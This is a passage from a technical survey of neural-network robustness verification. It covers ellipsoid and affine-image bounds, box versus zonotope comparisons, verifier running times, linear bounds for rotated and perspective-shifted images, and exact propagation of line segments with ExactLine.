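SDP-CROWN performs much worse on networks without this training. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, explain this by separating two losses. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of ReLU inputs with a larger one, and functional loss comes from the linear bound the certifier then constructs over that larger set. Both are propagation losses, since the certifier receives the exact ball.

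α-CROWN uses a box. Within a layer, some choice of slopes gives the exact minimum over that box, so α-CROWN has no functional loss there and all of its loss is geometric. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set, the intersection of the box with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. But a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN then has to enclose the tilted ellipsoid in an untilted one.

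A layer that computes z1 = x1 + 0.1x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1x2 maps the ball of radius 1 around zero to a thin ellipse along the diagonal, where z1 − z2 = 0.2x2 never exceeds 0.2. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in an axis-aligned one, here a circle of radius 1.414, on which z1 − z2 reaches 2. The box is no better, and neither is its intersection with the circle. The ReLU bounds therefore have to allow for differences ten times as large as the true maximum.

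The 2026 method adds the constraint that z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. The resulting set is the image of a ball or ellipsoid under an affine map, just as a zonotope is the image of a box. This set has no geometric loss at the first layer, but later layers include any loss from the earlier ellipsoids.

The method also optimises the slopes g to reduce functional loss. SDP-CROWN took its slopes from α-CROWN, which had chosen them for the box, and these can be poor for a smaller set.

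Using the tilted set exactly would require checking a condition on a large, dense matrix at every optimisation step. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check. They add each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries, rescaled by weights that the certifier can optimise, and every sum must stay below a given number. This loses some precision because absolute values discard signs, but it suits convolutional layers, where most entries are zero because two input values interact only if some convolution window contains both.

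The following results are for networks without Lipschitz training. Branching had a limit of 150 seconds per instance.

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branching | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
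| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (CNN-A-Adv), 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

LipNaive certifies nothing on any of these networks. Without branching, the affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for SDP-CROWN and less than 3 for α-CROWN. On the networks with Lipschitz training, the affine-image method's advantage over SDP-CROWN is only 2 to 11.5 percentage points.

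Another experiment added the changes one at a time and compared the lower bounds on the score differences, averaged over 20 images and nine wrong classes per image. Optimising the slopes, adding the affine image and optimising the rescaling weights each tightened the bounds further, so both losses affected the bounds on these networks. On networks with Lipschitz training, the variants gave almost the same bounds because the untilted ellipsoid was already close to the true set.

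### The first comparisons

The comparison of boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra on neural networks began with *AI2* in 2018. Gehr and colleagues took ten images from each of two datasets and allowed every pixel with brightness of at least 1 − δ to become brighter, independently of the others. These input sets are boxes, which all three domains represent exactly, so the experiment compares only propagation through the network. Six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per dataset.

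The largest fully connected networks had nine layers of 200 neurons.

| Dataset | Boxes | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

On the MNIST network, boxes proved no properties for δ above 0.005, while zonotopes proved at least half at every δ. On an MNIST network with convolutional layers, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, and boxes proved none. The gap was smaller on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where both proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ.

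General polyhedra took several days on the smallest networks, which had three layers of 20 neurons, so the paper gives no results for them.

*AI2* could also keep a set of up to N zonotopes instead of one. At a ReLU, it stored the two cases as separate zonotopes. If this produced more than N, it merged pairs whose bounding boxes had nearby centres until N were left. With N = 64, it proved 45 of the 60 properties on the large MNIST network, only two more than with single zonotopes. Yet Gehr and colleagues also write that the sets proved more properties at four different values of δ, which would require at least four more in total. At least one of these statements must be wrong. Either way, the gain was small compared with the step from boxes to zonotopes.

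Reluplex, the leading complete tool at the time, proved none of the 60 properties on this network with a limit of one hour per property, although it found some counterexamples. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, it proved 3 properties, while analysis with sets of zonotopes proved 57.

In one experiment, Gehr and colleagues used line segments as input sets. For each of 20 images, they computed the direction in which a standard attack moves the pixels, then searched for the longest segment in that direction that the zonotope analysis could certify. The average certified length parameter was 0.026 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.209 for the best of three defended networks. The experiment compared training methods and didn't repeat the proofs with boxes around the segments, so it doesn't show how much precision boxes would have lost.

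Later in 2018, the DeepZ paper reported a verified accuracy of 97% on a network with about 88,500 hidden neurons, for noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, with an average time of 133 seconds. The DeepPoly paper of 2019 reported better precision than earlier tools. The comparison of CROWN with Fast-Lin in the previous section supports this, since those two methods differ in much the same way as DeepPoly and DeepZ.

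### Why there is no fixed ranking

Overall results like these hide cases where the supposedly weaker method wins. On the shorter segment from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.2), the methods give these bounds:

| Method | h3 | y = h2 + h3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.8] |
| DeepZ | [−0.15, 0.2] | [−0.1, 0.6] |
| DeepPoly | [0, 0.2] | [−0.2, 0.6] |
| True range | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.6] |

On the same network and input set, DeepPoly is better than DeepZ for h3 and worse for y. Intervals have the best lower bound for y but the worst upper bound. The method that proves more therefore depends on the property as well as the network.

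### Running times on the same networks

In the broadest recent measurement of running time, Singh and colleagues ran eight analyses on 44 networks with their tool Scepter. Apart from rounding, Scepter produces the same bounds as the general implementation of each analysis, so it changes only the speed. The times below are in milliseconds per image on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and back-substitution only for the output.

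| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×100, CIFAR-10 | 410 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| 7×1024, CIFAR-10 | 6,144 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| ConvSuper, MNIST | 88,544 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 67 | 39 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,080 | 79 | 86 | 20,745 | 8,017 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 967,680 | 117 | 132 | not completed | 45,465 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 2,940,928 | 129 | 156 | not completed | 189,889 |
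| VGG-16, ImageNet | 13,555,712 | 2,381 | 2,396 | not completed | 908,540 |

The first two networks ran in batches of 100 images, ConvSuper in batches of ten, and the others one image at a time, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

DeepPoly takes about three times as long as intervals on the smallest network and almost 1,500 times as long on ResNet50. Some growth in this ratio is expected. For L fully connected layers of w neurons, intervals need on the order of Lw² multiplications, whereas DeepPoly needs on the order of L²w³ because it multiplies whole matrices for every pair of layers. DeepZ can reach the same order as DeepPoly if most neurons are unstable.

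DeepZ was faster on 26 of the 28 networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, and DeepPoly was faster on all 13 larger networks that both completed. The larger networks are convolutional or residual, which probably explains the difference. In these networks, each DeepPoly bound involves only a limited window of earlier neurons, while DeepZ starts with one generator per pixel and keeps adding more.

None of the other DeepPoly implementations in the study completed ResNet50 or VGG-16. The largest network any of them finished was ResNet34, which took GPUPoly 492 seconds per image, about eleven times as long as Scepter took. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and timed out on VGG-16.

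However, an analysis can finish without proving anything useful. The noise was 0.00004 per pixel on ResNet50, about a hundredth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, and 0.000075 on VGG-16. The comparison covers only running time and memory, not how tight the bounds were or how much noise these networks could be certified for.

Running time can also depend on how the network was trained. BoxPoly, another of the eight analyses, first uses intervals to find the stable neurons and then applies back-substitution only to the rest. It took 146 milliseconds on a ResNet18 trained for certification and 5,011 milliseconds on one trained on attacked images, even though the noise was 25 times smaller for the second network. DeepPoly's times on the two networks differed by only 4%, because it does the same work however many neurons are unstable.

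A fast analysis can make up for loose bounds if the certifier splits the input set into many pieces. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a controller for a quadrotor drone, using DeepPoly's bounds and the same splitting procedure with two tools. With Scepter, the procedure examined a median of 6.27 million pieces per second and proved all 80 properties within 19 seconds each. With the library auto_LiRPA, it proved 12 within 25 seconds. On a second benchmark, which covered safety certificates for nine control systems, it solved 33 of 36 instances with Scepter and 32 with auto_LiRPA. Both benchmarks concern control systems, which have few inputs.

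α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also combines fast bounds with splitting. But most input sets in the competition are boxes, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well the tools handle balls or segments. A tool that is excellent on boxes has no advantage if the box enclosing a ball or segment already contains a counterexample.

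## Pixel bounds for rotations and other image changes

Unlike balls and segments, the set of all rotations of one image has no short exact formula, because each pixel's value depends on the angle through sines, cosines and interpolation. A certifier therefore has to enclose this set in a simpler one before it can start.

### One angle, many pixels

To rotate an image by an angle θ, a program goes through the pixels of the new image and works out where in the original each one comes from. With the origin at the centre of the image, the pixel at (i, j) comes from the point

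(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ).

This point usually lies between pixels, so the program interpolates. The most common method is bilinear interpolation. It takes the square formed by the four nearest pixels and measures how far across (a) and how far up (b) the point lies, as fractions of the side. The new value is

(1 − a)(1 − b) p00 + a(1 − b) p10 + (1 − a)b p01 + ab p11,

where the four p's are the brightness values at the corners.

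As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc and the value changes smoothly until the point enters the next square. There the formula switches to a different set of four pixels, so the slope can jump, although the value stays continuous. A point ten pixels from the centre moves about 0.17 pixels per degree, so a 30-degree rotation takes it through several squares.

The rotations of an MNIST image form a curve in 784-dimensional pixel space. As with MetaRoom's camera movements, the true set is one-dimensional, while the smallest box containing it has one dimension for each pixel that changes. The straight segment between the original and the rotated image is a different set from the curve. Its midpoint shows the digit twice, at half brightness.

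Scaling and shearing also depend on one number each, and a translation depends on two. The methods below handle them the same way as rotations, with different formulas for the point.

### Constant bounds in DeepPoly

In the DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues enclosed the rotated images in a box by running the rotation program on intervals instead of numbers, which gave a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. Their program used a slightly different interpolation, in which a pixel's weight falls with its distance from the sampled point. The original image could also be a box, so the proofs also covered noise added before the rotation.

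For wide angle ranges, these boxes were too large to prove anything, so Singh and colleagues split the range into n equal parts, as other certifiers split a box, and ran the network analysis on each part.

Bounding the pixels is quicker than analysing the network, so they divided each of the n parts into m smaller ones, computed a box for each, and passed only the smallest box containing all m boxes to the network analysis. This removes much of the looseness that comes from running the rotation program on intervals. But the result is still a box, so it does not record which pixel values belong to the same angle.

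### Linear bounds in DeepG

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) replaced each pixel's constant lower and upper bounds with two linear functions of the rotation angle. Its tool, DeepG, looks for the bounding lines with the smallest average distance from the pixel's true value.

Consider a made-up pixel whose value over a rotation from 0 to 10 degrees is

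v(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ − 0.005θ².

The pixel's value rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over a 10-degree rotation, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best constant bounds are 0.2 and 0.7, and the area between them over this range is 5.

DeepG starts with the pixel's value at a few sampled angles. Suppose the angles are 2, 5 and 8 degrees, and the values are 0.38, 0.575 and 0.68. A linear program finds the line that stays at or below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. Here the line is 0.28 + 0.05θ, which passes through the first and last samples. It is not yet a sound lower bound, because at 0 degrees it gives 0.28, which is above the pixel's value of 0.2.

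The next step bounds how far the line rises above the curve anywhere in the range. The difference between the two,

0.08 − 0.05θ + 0.005θ²,

never changes by more than 0.05 per degree, so 0.05 is a Lipschitz constant for it. Divide the range into ten parts of one degree and evaluate the difference at their midpoints. The largest value is 0.05625, at 0.5 and 9.5 degrees. No angle is more than half a degree from a midpoint, so the difference is at most 0.05625 + 0.025 = 0.08125 everywhere. Lowering the line by that amount gives the sound bound 0.19875 + 0.05θ. The smallest sufficient shift is 0.08, so the coarse grid costs very little.

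The upper line, 0.325 + 0.05θ, touches the curve at 5 degrees and needs no shift. The ideal lower line, 0.2 + 0.05θ, is 0.125 below it at every angle, so the area between them is 1.25 instead of 5.

For the second step, DeepG repeatedly splits the part of the parameter range that could still contain the largest violation, rather than using a fixed grid, and stops when the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. It bounds the rate of change by computing the derivative with interval arithmetic. The final bounds are sound for any choice of samples, since poor samples only lead to a larger shift. Balunović and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the lines are, with high probability, as close to the best possible ones as the tolerance allows.

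The paper's example is a pixel of a handwritten digit over rotations from 0 to 45 degrees. Five samples give the lower line 1.07 − 0.9φ, with φ in radians. The optimisation puts the largest violation between 0.08 and 0.10, so lowering the line by 0.10 gives the sound bound 0.97 − 0.9φ.

### What the lines keep

Because all pixels share the same angle, the linear bounds have benefits beyond their smaller area. For example, if a second pixel has value 0.9 − v(θ), it darkens as the first brightens, and the two values always sum to 0.9.

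Constant bounds put both pixels in [0.2, 0.7], so their sum could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. The linear bounds for the second pixel are 0.575 − 0.05θ and 0.7 − 0.05θ. When the certifier adds them to the first pixel's linear bounds, the angle θ cancels and the sum lies between 0.775 and 1.025. The certifier can therefore prove that the sum is at least 0.7 with the linear bounds but not with the constant ones.

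A tool that accepts only per-pixel constants has to take the lowest point of the lower line and the highest point of the upper line, which gives [0.2, 0.825] for the first pixel. This interval no longer shows how the pixel depends on the angle, and it is wider than the pixel's true range, so computing constants directly would have been better in this case.

The linear form needs four numbers per pixel for a one-parameter change, compared with two for a box. DeepPoly can use it with little modification, because DeepPoly's bounds may refer to earlier variables. The angle becomes a variable that comes before the pixels, and back-substitution goes one step further, from the pixels to the angle.

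Some input loss remains because, at any fixed angle, each pixel can take any value between its two lines independently of the others. In the example, the upper and lower lines have the same slope, so the enclosure is a zonotope with one generator for the angle and one for each pixel. In general, the slopes differ and the enclosure is a polyhedron.

### DeepG compared with intervals

Balunović and colleagues took 100 random test images per dataset and discarded those that the network misclassified. They passed either DeepG's lines or interval bounds to DeepPoly, divided the parameter range the same way for both, and let the interval method refine its bounds for about as long as DeepG ran. The networks had 9,618 neurons for MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. All were trained on transformed images and on images altered by an attack.

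| Dataset | Transformation | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation, ±30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | translation, ±2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation, ±10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 0% | 54.2% |

On the first network, 100 random rotations per image changed no label, so the images that DeepG failed to certify may well be robust. The interval bounds were computed with interval arithmetic, which can make them wider than the pixels' true ranges. The table therefore doesn't show how much of DeepG's gain comes from keeping the angle in its bounds and how much comes from avoiding loose arithmetic.

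A second comparison also included linear bounds computed one operation at a time. The paper calls this method "Polyhedra", but it is DeepPoly with special rules for the additions and multiplications in the transformation.

| Transformation | Intervals | "Polyhedra" | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, ±0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling, ±4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing, ±10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

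Both linear methods preserve the relation between pixel values and the transformation parameters. The operation-by-operation method loses some precision at every step, whereas DeepG fits its linear bounds directly to the final pixel value.

The distance between the lines depends mostly on the tolerance. For rotations of ±2° combined with scaling of ±5%, using 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1 gave an average distance of 0.032, and 54.8% of the images were certified. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 cut the distance to 0.010 and raised the certified share to 96.5%, while the time rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance, the distance fell to 0.005 and the certified share rose to 98.2%, but the time increased to 46.1 seconds.

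Training changes how much the enclosure matters. For rotations of ±2° on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 91.1% of the images on a residual network trained on attacked images, while intervals certified 1.3%. On a larger network that had gone through certified training, DeepG certified 82.2% and intervals 77.8%. But that network classified only 40.2% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 83.8% for the first. Computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds on average, while the network analysis took 528 seconds per image on the first network and 1,652 on the second.

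### Several lines per pixel

A single line fits poorly when a pixel's value rises and then falls. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) allow several lines on each side. The lower bound is the largest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the smallest of the upper lines. They fit each line to the samples in its own part of the range but require it to be a valid bound at all samples. They then shift the bounds using the same kind of Lipschitz argument as DeepG.

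For the made-up pixel, adding a second upper line tightens the upper bound. The lines that touch the curve at 2.5 and 7.5 degrees are 0.23125 + 0.075θ and 0.48125 + 0.025θ, and they cross at 5 degrees. A second lower line would not tighten the lower bound, because the curve bends downwards and no convex lower bound can be higher than the straight line between its ends.

| Bounds on the pixel | Area |
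|---|---|
| Two constants | 5 |
| One line on each side | 1.25 |
| One line below, two above | 0.94 |
| Any number of lines | at least 0.83 |

The last row shows the area between the curve and the line that joins its ends. The enclosure is convex no matter how many lines bound it, so it can't exclude that region.

Batten and colleagues used at most two lines on each side and passed the result to Venus, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. They tested 50 MNIST images without dividing the parameter range, with a 30-minute limit per query. On a convolutional network, the certified share for 10-degree rotations rose from 20% with single lines to 48%, and the average time fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds. For translations, the certified share rose from 0% to 32%.

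The same experiments show why a counterexample from an enclosure needs checking. For shearing on a small network, 20% of images were certified and 80% had a "valid" counterexample when each bound was a single line. With piecewise-linear bounds, 26% were certified and 74% had a counterexample, so at least three of the 50 images moved from falsified to certified. If the proofs are sound, the earlier counterexamples for those images were in the enclosure but could not be produced by shearing the image.

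The gain over DeepG's published results is smaller, and much of it comes from the verifier.

| Test | DeepG's lines, DeepPoly | Single lines, Venus | Piecewise lines, Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% (37.9 s) | 92.9% (28.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% (239.5 s) | 66.0% (204.9 s) |

Here the range was divided into parts. A pixel's curve is nearly straight over a short part, so a second line adds little. Batten and colleagues argue against relying on such division because it requires a separate verifier run for each part.

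### More and smaller parts

Whether division takes too long depends on how quickly each part can be processed. Super-DeepG, the tool from Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) in *Certified geometric robustness*, keeps DeepG's single lines but computes them on a graphics processor.

It replaces both of DeepG's slow steps. An optimal lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up. A formula gives the best slope for a line through a given sample, so the tool tries every sample and keeps the best result. It then bounds the violation on a fixed grid, as in the ten-part calculation above, and does this for all pixels at once. Using more than ten samples brought no significant gain.

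The shares below are out of all 100 test images, including misclassified ones.

| Test | Width of each part | Certified by both | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 48.4 s | 1.14 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 210.7 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 7.58 s |

The 86% in the first row and DeepG's earlier 87.8% are the same result, the first as a share of all 100 images and the second as a share of the 98 classified correctly. With parts of one degree, both tools certified all 98. Narrower parts were therefore enough to certify the images that DeepG had missed in 2019, without a new kind of enclosure. The times overstate the effect of the new formulas because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card, though DeepG's step-by-step search is also hard to run on a graphics card.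 Super-DeepG was faster with more parts because the narrower parts allowed a coarser grid and fewer samples.

Using narrower parts tightens linear bounds more than constant bounds. Dividing the made-up pixel's range into k equal parts reduces the total area between constant bounds from 5 to 5/k, and the area between linear bounds from 1.25 to 1.25/k². With ten parts, the areas are 0.5 and 0.0125.

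On the MNIST test with 6-degree parts, the piecewise-linear method certified 91% of all images and took 28.3 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues could not run the method themselves, so they took these figures from the earlier publication. The method is more precise for parts of the same width, but it also used a stronger verifier.

FGV is a fast method that uses intervals for the pixels and divides the rotation range into extremely narrow parts. In tests on CIFAR-10 rotations of ±10°, it certified 19% with parts of 0.0002 degrees and 23% with parts of 0.00002 degrees. Making the parts another ten times narrower gave no improvement and took 443 seconds, while Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.9 seconds with ten samples. With exact arithmetic, the percentage certified by intervals would not level off like this, so rounding errors may be the cause.

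Super-DeepG loses this advantage on networks trained for FGV. Both methods certified about 63% on CIFAR-10 in about one second. On MNIST, both certified about 94%, but FGV took 0.002 seconds and Super-DeepG took 0.17.

Super-DeepG also certified rotations of ±5° for a TinyImageNet classifier with no geometric training. The classifier labeled 59 of 100 images correctly without rotation, and Super-DeepG certified 18 of the 100 in 3.73 seconds each. FGV certified 10 before running out of memory.

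### Camera movements

Turning a camera sideways changes the perspective in a way that rotating the image within its plane cannot reproduce. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends piecewise-linear bounds to such changes in perspective. A homography maps one view of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway, to another view of it. If the camera turns without changing position, the map is also correct for scenes that are not flat.

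The position from which a pixel gets its value is now given by a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the camera angle. If the denominator reaches zero, the position jumps and there is no Lipschitz constant. For sideways turns, this happened only at angles of 72 to 90 degrees, far outside the ranges tested. Within those ranges, Durand and colleagues derive the largest rate of change from the formula.

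They also improved the 2024 method, which had used a second line on only one side of each pixel's curve. The new version's enclosure is slightly smaller and much faster to compute on ordinary rotations, the only kind that both versions support.

| Dataset and range | Area, 2024 version | Area, 2026 version | Time, 2024 version | Time, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 0.00948 | 0.00942 | 87.6 s | 7.0 s |
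| CIFAR-10, 5° | 0.01094 | 0.01083 | 910.3 s | 98.7 s |
| MNIST, 20° | 0.0933 | 0.0881 | 90.3 s | 36.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 0.151 | 0.140 | 891.0 s | 530.9 s |

The fractions of images certified against actual camera movements were mostly low. The next table gives them for three networks from the verification competition, each tested on 100 images with turns between 0 and 5 degrees. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

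| Camera turn | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (rotation within the image) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

On MNIST, computing the bounds took 42 seconds and verification took 8 seconds. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 1,859 seconds and verification took 41 seconds. On GTSRB, verification took 5,324 seconds and 178 queries timed out. For a pilot-assistance classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of the images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for turns of one degree.

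Durand and colleagues attribute these numbers to weaknesses of the networks. They may be right, but a low certified fraction alone doesn't show this, because the enclosure also contains images that no camera position produces. They used a single enclosure for each full range of camera movement. On MNIST, the certified fraction for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. Splitting the wider ranges into narrower parts, each with its own enclosure, could raise these fractions.

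### Several moving objects

A robot arm with two joints needs more than one transformation because each link turns separately. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) divide the scene into objects, each with its own image, transformation and mask marking the pixels it covers.

DeepG computes linear bounds for every object and every mask, and the certifier then combines the objects into one image. Where a mask has value a, the pixel's brightness is a times the object's brightness plus 1 − a times the background's. The mask value and the brightness both depend on the joint angles, so their product is not linear, and a modified version of CROWN bounds it by linear functions. This gives one pair of linear bounds per pixel for the complete image.

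This avoids two other ways of handling such images. Some certifiers write the transformation as extra network layers, which Estornell and colleagues say often gives loose bounds. Others describe the possible images with a generative model, whose output may differ from what the camera would record.

The images go to a neural network that controls the arm, so the aim is to enclose all the states the arm can reach rather than to certify a label. The certifier bounds the controller's action, uses the equations of motion to bound the next state, and repeats from those bounds.

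Estornell and colleagues tested three simulated systems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a two-link arm. These are the times for bounding the images at one time step, in seconds:

| System | 10 × 10 pixels | 50 × 50 pixels | 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 1.13 | 4.32 |
| Pole on a cart | 2.48 | 5.96 | 17.28 |
| Two-link arm | 2.34 | 6.03 | 26.20 |

They measured precision by the gap between the computed bounds and the most extreme states found by simulation. The gap grew with every time step, and for the two-link arm it grew fastest with the largest images. Image size may not be the reason, because a separate controller was trained for each size.

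Part of the growth occurs because each step ends with a box, meaning a lower and an upper bound for each state variable, and the next step starts from every combination of values within those bounds. The linear bounds preserve the relation between the pixels and the joint angles within a step, but the box discards the relations between the angles and speeds before the next step.

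## Line segments followed exactly through a network

The methods for rotations all enclose a curve of images in a larger set. For a straight segment of inputs to a ReLU network, a program can compute the exact set of outputs, so no enclosure is needed. Star sets already did this for the two-pixel segment by splitting it at α = 0. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes a simpler algorithm, ExactLine, which stores only a list of points on the segment.

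### One layer at a time

ExactLine starts with the endpoints p and q of the segment. Every point between them has the form p + α(q − p), with α between 0 and 1.

An affine layer maps the point a fraction α of the way from p to q to the point the same fraction of the way from Wp + b to Wq + b. The result is another line segment, so the algorithm only has to compute the two new endpoints.

A ReLU layer can bend the segment. Coordinate i changes at a constant rate from p_i to q_i, so it changes sign at most once. If it does, the change happens at

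α = p_i / (p_i − q_i).

ExactLine computes this fraction for every coordinate that changes sign, sorts the fractions and places a breakpoint at each one. Between neighbouring breakpoints every coordinate keeps its sign, so ReLU either copies it or sets it to zero. ReLU is therefore linear on each piece and only needs to be applied to the breakpoints.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a made-up network that takes a person's age a and income m, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. The outputs are ReLU(−1.7a + m + 3) and ReLU(2a − 1.3m + 3). Suppose income rises evenly from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The input of the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along, while the input of the second falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero at two thirds. The outputs therefore trace three connected line segments through the points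 (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0).

In a deeper network, each piece of the chain enters the next layer as a straight segment, and the algorithm repeats the same steps on it. The algorithm also records where each breakpoint lies on the original input segment. The network is affine on each piece, so a new breakpoint halfway along a piece comes from the input halfway along the corresponding stretch of the original segment.

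In exact arithmetic, the final chain is the set of outputs that the segment produces. A linear inequality that holds at both ends of a piece holds on the whole piece, so the certifier can prove a property by checking the breakpoints alone. The method is therefore sound and complete for segments. If the property fails on part of a piece, one more interpolation gives the point where the failure begins.

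Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine to find where a collision-avoidance network for aircraft changes its advice. Along a line of inputs where only the distance to an approaching plane varies, they found a stretch where the network advises a strong left turn inside a longer stretch where it advises a weak one. Their evenly spaced samples had missed the strong-turn stretch.

The implementation uses floating-point numbers, so its breakpoints can be slightly misplaced. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider these errors small and unlikely to matter in practice, but don't bound them. ExactLine also covers max-pooling, which is piecewise linear and returns the largest value in each window of neurons. It doesn't cover smooth functions such as tanh, because they turn a straight segment into a curve.

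### How many pieces there can be

Take a network with L ReLU layers of N neurons each. When one straight piece enters a ReLU layer, each neuron adds at most one breakpoint, so at most N + 1 pieces come out. Each of these can split into N + 1 pieces at the next layer, and affine layers add none. After L layers there are at most

(N + 1)^L

pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur state the bound as O(N^L), which grows at the same rate for a fixed number of layers.

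Some networks reach this maximum. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the largest possible number of pieces is exactly (N + 1)^L for networks with one input and at least three ReLUs per layer. In its construction, the pieces from one layer replicate as more layers follow. This can happen when a layer's output passes back and forth over the same values, because each breakpoint of the next layer then occurs once on every pass.

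In a layer with k unstable neurons, a line segment requires at most k + 1 cases, while a general input set can require 2^k. The segment needs so few because it crosses each neuron's boundary at most once.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) gives a bound of O((N²)^L). This agrees with the O(N^L) bound but looks much larger because L is defined differently. The paper's tool, GCert, sends a segment through two networks in a row, first one that produces images and then the classifier. L is the number of layers in each network, so there are 2L in total, and N^(2L) equals (N²)^L.

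Real networks stay well below the maximum, which is about 10^20 pieces for ten layers of 100 neurons. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) argues that the average number of pieces along a line should grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, which is only 1,000 in this example. The argument applies to networks with random initial weights, and to trained networks as long as their gradients and biases remain well behaved. It concerns averages, so a particular network can still have many more pieces.

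Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces on lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images, for three convolutional networks.

| Network | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|
| convsmall | 2,583 |
| convmedium | 3,579 |
| convbig | 14,065 |

The averages exclude outliers, lines on which a related sampling method needed more than 1,000 samples. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mainly because of very large max-pooling layers, and often needed hundreds of gigabytes to store the neuron values for thousands of breakpoints.

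The number of pieces also depends on the training method and the direction of the line. Networks trained with DiffAI, a certified training method, had up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary ones over the same distance. In ordinary networks, a line towards an adversarial image typically crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction, so the segments most likely to contain a counterexample tend to take longer to follow.

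### A generative model with one bend

A generative model is a network that maps a point in a low-dimensional latent space to an image. When the latent point moves along a straight segment, the image can change in ways that a straight segment of pixel values cannot describe, such as a head turning from left to right. If the model is piecewise linear, ExactLine can compute all the resulting images as a chain of line segments in pixel space.

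The following model has one latent number t, between 0 and 1, and produces the two pixels

- x1 = 0.2 + 0.6t
- x2 = 0.8 + 0.2t − 1.6 ReLU(t − 0.5).

The ReLU's input changes sign at t = 0.5, so the images form a chain of two segments, one from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.9) and one from (0.5, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.2). The chain has the same endpoints as the two-pixel segment used so far but passes through brighter images.

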